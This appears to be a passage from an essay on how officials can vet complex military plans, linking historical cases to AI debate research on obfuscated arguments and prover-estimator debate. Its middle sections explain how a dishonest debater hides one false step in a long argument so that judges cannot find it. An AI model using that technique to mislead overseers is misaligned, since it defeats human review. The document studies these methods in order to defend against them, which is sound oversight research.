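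Holloway's group blamed the cancellation on an unexpected rate of helicopter failures and on poor visibility, and listed the handling of desert dust among the major issues. Poor visibility is like the power station because it affects every aircraft at once. In an invented example, if each of eight helicopters has an independent 10 percent chance of dropping out, at least six will remain about 96 percent of the time. If flying conditions raise that chance to 25 percent for all of them, the figure falls to about 68 percent. Two spare helicopters could therefore look sufficient if the estimate left out conditions that affect the whole group.

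The case is weaker evidence for outside review than it might seem. Holloway's group judged the plan feasible and the decision to go ahead justified, and thought none of the alternatives it identified could have guaranteed success. The group also had the benefit of hindsight. An internal government assessment published by the State Department was harsher and called the evidence "very disturbing". Independent reviewers can still be experts. The group included only experienced officers, partly because civilians would have needed a long time to learn the technical details.

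### The deployment list, 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the American armed forces' deployment list set the order in which units would move, based on what they needed from each other. A combat brigade, for instance, needs port crews to unload its vehicles and truck companies to bring it fuel. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his civilian staff disliked approving one enormous list, so they broke it into smaller requests and examined each separately. As a result, support units, including truck companies, arrived late, according to *On Point* (2004), the US Army's own history of the invasion, by Gregory Fontenot and colleagues.

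The planners knew about these links, but anyone reading one request at a time could easily miss them. A civilian who removed or delayed a truck company changed a single line, which didn't show which brigades would run short of fuel.

Rumsfeld had good reasons for changing the process. The old list was slow and inflexible, and activating all of it would have shown that war was coming while diplomats were still negotiating. Smaller requests let the government wait to call up reservists until it knew whether it needed them. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, accepted a plan that began with a smaller force and added units as it advanced. His troops took Baghdad in about three weeks despite the supply problems. Whether the force was large enough to occupy the country afterwards is a separate question.

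An official could make a similar mistake with the island plan by moving a water-purification unit from the first ship to the last to make room for more infantry. The loading list would still add up, but the first soldiers ashore would have no clean water. Reviewers should therefore send objections back to the planner and ask what else a change would affect, instead of editing the list themselves.

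### An argument with one false step

Officials could discover many hidden dependencies by asking the right person. A harder case is when everyone knows that the argument for a plan contains a mistake, but nobody can find it.

Whole numbers provide an example. A composite number is the product of smaller whole numbers, such as 15 = 3 × 5, and a prime number is not. Mathematicians can prove that a number is composite without finding its factors. If 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. But 2¹⁴ is 16,384, and the remainder is 4, so 15 is composite. Computers can quickly run this kind of test on numbers with hundreds of digits, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor them quickly.

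Suppose a dishonest debater wants to persuade a judge that a 600-digit composite number is prime. The number is the product of two different primes, so exactly one of them is smaller than the number's square root. The debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. Of these claims, 999 are true and one is false. The honest opponent knows that one is false, but neither debater knows which, because identifying it would mean narrowing down where the factor lies, which is a hard problem.

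AI researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how it emerged when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to find. They chose a supporting claim that sounded reasonable but had about an even chance of being false if their answer was wrong, then supported that claim in the same way, and so on. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

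The judge can't safely side with whoever says there must be a mistake, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the example with factors would make a debate fail, since an honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the short proof would be much easier to find. They were more worried about long arguments in ordinary language, where the honest and dishonest versions look alike.

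To support the claim that a brigade can hold out for 60 days, a planner might list 1,000 items and claim that the stock of each will last that long. A critic who has seen similar brigades run short after 40 days may be sure that something is wrong but not know which entry to challenge.

Checking entries at random is little help. If one of q steps is false and the official checks m different steps chosen at random, the chance of finding the false one is the number of selections that include it divided by the number of all possible selections:

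C(q − 1, m − 1) / C(q, m) = m/q.

C(q, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from q. If one of 1,000 entries is false, 20 checks have a 2 percent chance of finding it, and a 95 percent chance would take 950 checks. If 50 entries were false, 20 checks would find at least one about 64 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that random checking can support an argument only if the argument is short, or robust enough that it is wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. A critic who can narrow a single mistake down to 100 entries raises the official's chance of finding it with 20 checks from 2 percent to 20 percent.

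### Prover-estimator debate

In ordinary debate, an honest critic has to find the false step to win. Researchers proposed different rules in 2025, under which the critic only has to be suitably uncertain. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer, and another, the estimator, gives probabilities. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version of the proof.

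Suppose the prover claims that the brigade will have enough drinking water for 30 days.

1. The estimator gives a probability that the claim is true, say 0.3. The prover receives a small initial reward if a random draw with that probability matches its own answer.
2. The prover says whether 0.3 is too high, too low or about right. It chooses too low, then divides the claim into three parts: the wells, a tanker ship and a purification unit will each work. Any two would supply enough water.
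3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to fail together.
4. A computer works out whether these probabilities fit the original 0.3. If the estimator now gives each part an independent 0.9, the claim has a probability of 0.972. The prover was right that 0.3 was too low, so its expected gain is proportional to the difference of 0.672.
5. The prover picks the part where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the debate continues with that part. Rewards grow from round to round.
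6. Once a part is simple enough, a person decides whether it is true. The prover again gains if it correctly said that the estimator's probability was too high or too low.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. An estimator that wrongly insists on 0.3 can avoid a loss in step 4 by giving each part a probability of about 0.363, which implies 0.3 for the whole claim. But then the prover picks the part about the tanker ship, the official confirms with the shipping company that the ship holds enough water, and the estimator is wrong by 0.637.

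A prover with an obfuscated argument gains almost nothing. Suppose the same 1,000 ranges are split into ten groups of 100, and each of those into ten smaller groups of ten. The estimator assigns a probability of 1 that the number is not prime, and 0.1 that any given large group contains the false claim. When the prover picks a large group, the estimator assigns 0.01 to each smaller group within it. When the prover picks one of those, the estimator assigns 0.001 to each single range. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from inconsistency. If the prover claims that 0.001 is too high for the last range, it gains 0.001 when the range has no factor and loses 0.999 when it does. Its average gain is 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

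Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for each side. An honest prover that can break down its claim suitably, and knows the truth of every part, can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful. Here d is the number of times the prover splits the claim, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Against any particular prover, honest or not, there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computing power, that limits the prover's average reward to

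(share of answers that are right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin. With ρ at 1.5 and three splits, an honest prover can expect at least 0.198, while one that gives the right answer 60 percent of the time can be held to about 0.119 plus the margin. Training on these rewards should therefore push the prover toward correct answers.

### Why the argument has to be stable

The guarantee for an honest prover holds only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose all the parts are true, but a judge gives each at most an ε chance of being false. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance of the whole claim failing is then at most ρ × ε, however the failures depend on one another.

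| What the claim needs | Greatest chance that it fails | Value of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two ports | ε | 1 |
| Any two of three water sources | 1.5ε | 1.5 |
| All 1,000 supply entries | 1,000ε (up to certainty) | 1,000 |

The first row covers the power station. With ε at 0.1, the definition allows for a 10 percent chance that both ports are closed, because it considers the worst possible dependence between the closures. An argument that needs all 1,000 entries is far more fragile, since a doubt of 0.1 percent about each would be enough to defeat it.

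The 2025 version got the stability condition wrong by using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one part is true given the others. Three researchers, who are now co-authors, found the error and corrected it by using each part's overall probability.

Under these rules, an honest prover with a true but fragile argument will usually lose, because the judge can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust arguments that need many imprecise human judgments to fit together exactly. Most officers would probably distrust plans like that too, but some good operations are fragile, especially those that rely on surprise.

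The guarantees also concern rewards averaged over many debates, so an official can't use them to judge whether a particular plan is sound. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one, and the amount of computation it allows for grows very quickly with the number of parts in each split. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work.

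### Plans built for checking

A ministry can ask for plans that make dependencies easier to see. For each port, ship and unit, the planner would list what it needs, such as electricity, fuel, crews and permission, and who supplies it. The planner would then do the same for each supplier. Sorting the list by supplier would show that both ports depend on the power station. A computer could also remove each supplier in turn and test whether the brigade can still land. With 500 suppliers, that takes 500 runs, and removing every possible pair takes 124,750.

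The ministry can require a planner that multiplies two probabilities to explain why the events are independent. Until the planner does, the official uses the worst case, which for the two ports is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. This rule is easy to apply but can be much too pessimistic. A plan with seven independent ports would also get 10 percent until somebody showed that they were independent.

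A more demanding option is to require the complete argument for a plan, written so that people can check every step. Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a form of debate with this requirement in 2024, and it avoids the obfuscated arguments problem. For software, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be short in its own terms but so long when broken into steps a person could judge that even the AI can't write it out. If the length grew with the cube of the original, 1,000 steps of the AI's reasoning would become a billion.

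Even a list of suppliers takes time, because somebody has to ask the electricity company which lines serve the ports. The list would also show an enemy what to attack. The ministry could reduce that risk by replacing names with codes, so that the reviewer sees only that both ports depend on supplier 17. Ministry staff should assign the codes, because a dishonest planner could list the same station under two names. A planner that has to document every link will also tend to choose simpler operations, so the military may lose some advantage.

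### Refusing what nobody can explain

An official can also refuse any plan whose reasons remain unclear. Suppose a plan that the official understands has an 80 percent chance of success. A superhuman plan is supposed to have a 95 percent chance, but only 30 percent if its argument contains a hidden mistake. If s is the chance that the argument is sound, the superhuman plan is better when

0.95s + 0.30(1 − s) > 0.80,

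which requires s to be above about 0.77. An official who is only 60 percent sure should choose the simpler plan. If the superhuman plan was sound after all, refusing it gave up 15 percentage points. A rival government that accepts such plans might gain that advantage, though it would also suffer the failures.

A ministry can realistically reject a military plan only if another is ready. Bethmann Hollweg could have refused to attack Liège, but without an eastern deployment plan he had nothing to put in its place. A ministry that wants to be able to refuse has to fund a second plan and keep it up to date.

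Explanations also take time and can expose secrets. A landing might be safe on a particular night because a spy has supplied the neighbor's patrol schedule, and the planner may not be allowed to tell the official that. But the official shouldn't accept secrecy as a complete answer, because Holloway's group found that better security planning would have allowed most of the measures left out in 1980. One or two outside reviewers with full access could hear the explanation and tell the official whether it is sound.

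### Committing in stages

Some dependencies will stay hidden until somebody tries to use the port. A government can limit the damage by first sending one ship with engineers and a small force. The other five ships would follow only after the engineers had unloaded the first, tested the wells and run the cranes on backup power. If there is a 10 percent chance that the plan has a fatal flaw, and a 70 percent chance that the first ship would reveal it, this approach cuts the chance of sending the whole brigade into a flawed operation from 10 percent to 3 percent.

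Unlike the other two remedies, a trial doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the flaw or to be honest about it. But the trial has to resemble the real landing. One ship may unload easily at a port that can't handle six, and a few hundred soldiers won't run the wells dry even if the full force would.

Waiting two days for the engineers' report would increase the number of late landings from 30 to 50 in the earlier set of 80 cases, which varied the unloading times, diversions and date of the neighbor's move. The first ship would also reveal the plan, and the neighbor could block the port or attack the small force before the rest arrived. Without surprise, the full landing might be more dangerous than if all six ships had sailed together.

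Turning back has its own risks. The rescue force in 1980 had a clear rule for stopping and followed it, but eight men died as it prepared to leave. The piecemeal deployments before the Iraq war also kept options open, but they separated combat units from their support. A stage can also look reversible when it isn't, as German mobilization did to anyone who didn't know about the planned attack on Liège. Before approving each stage, the official should ask what will start automatically, how the force would withdraw, and the last hour at which an order to stop would still reach the ships.
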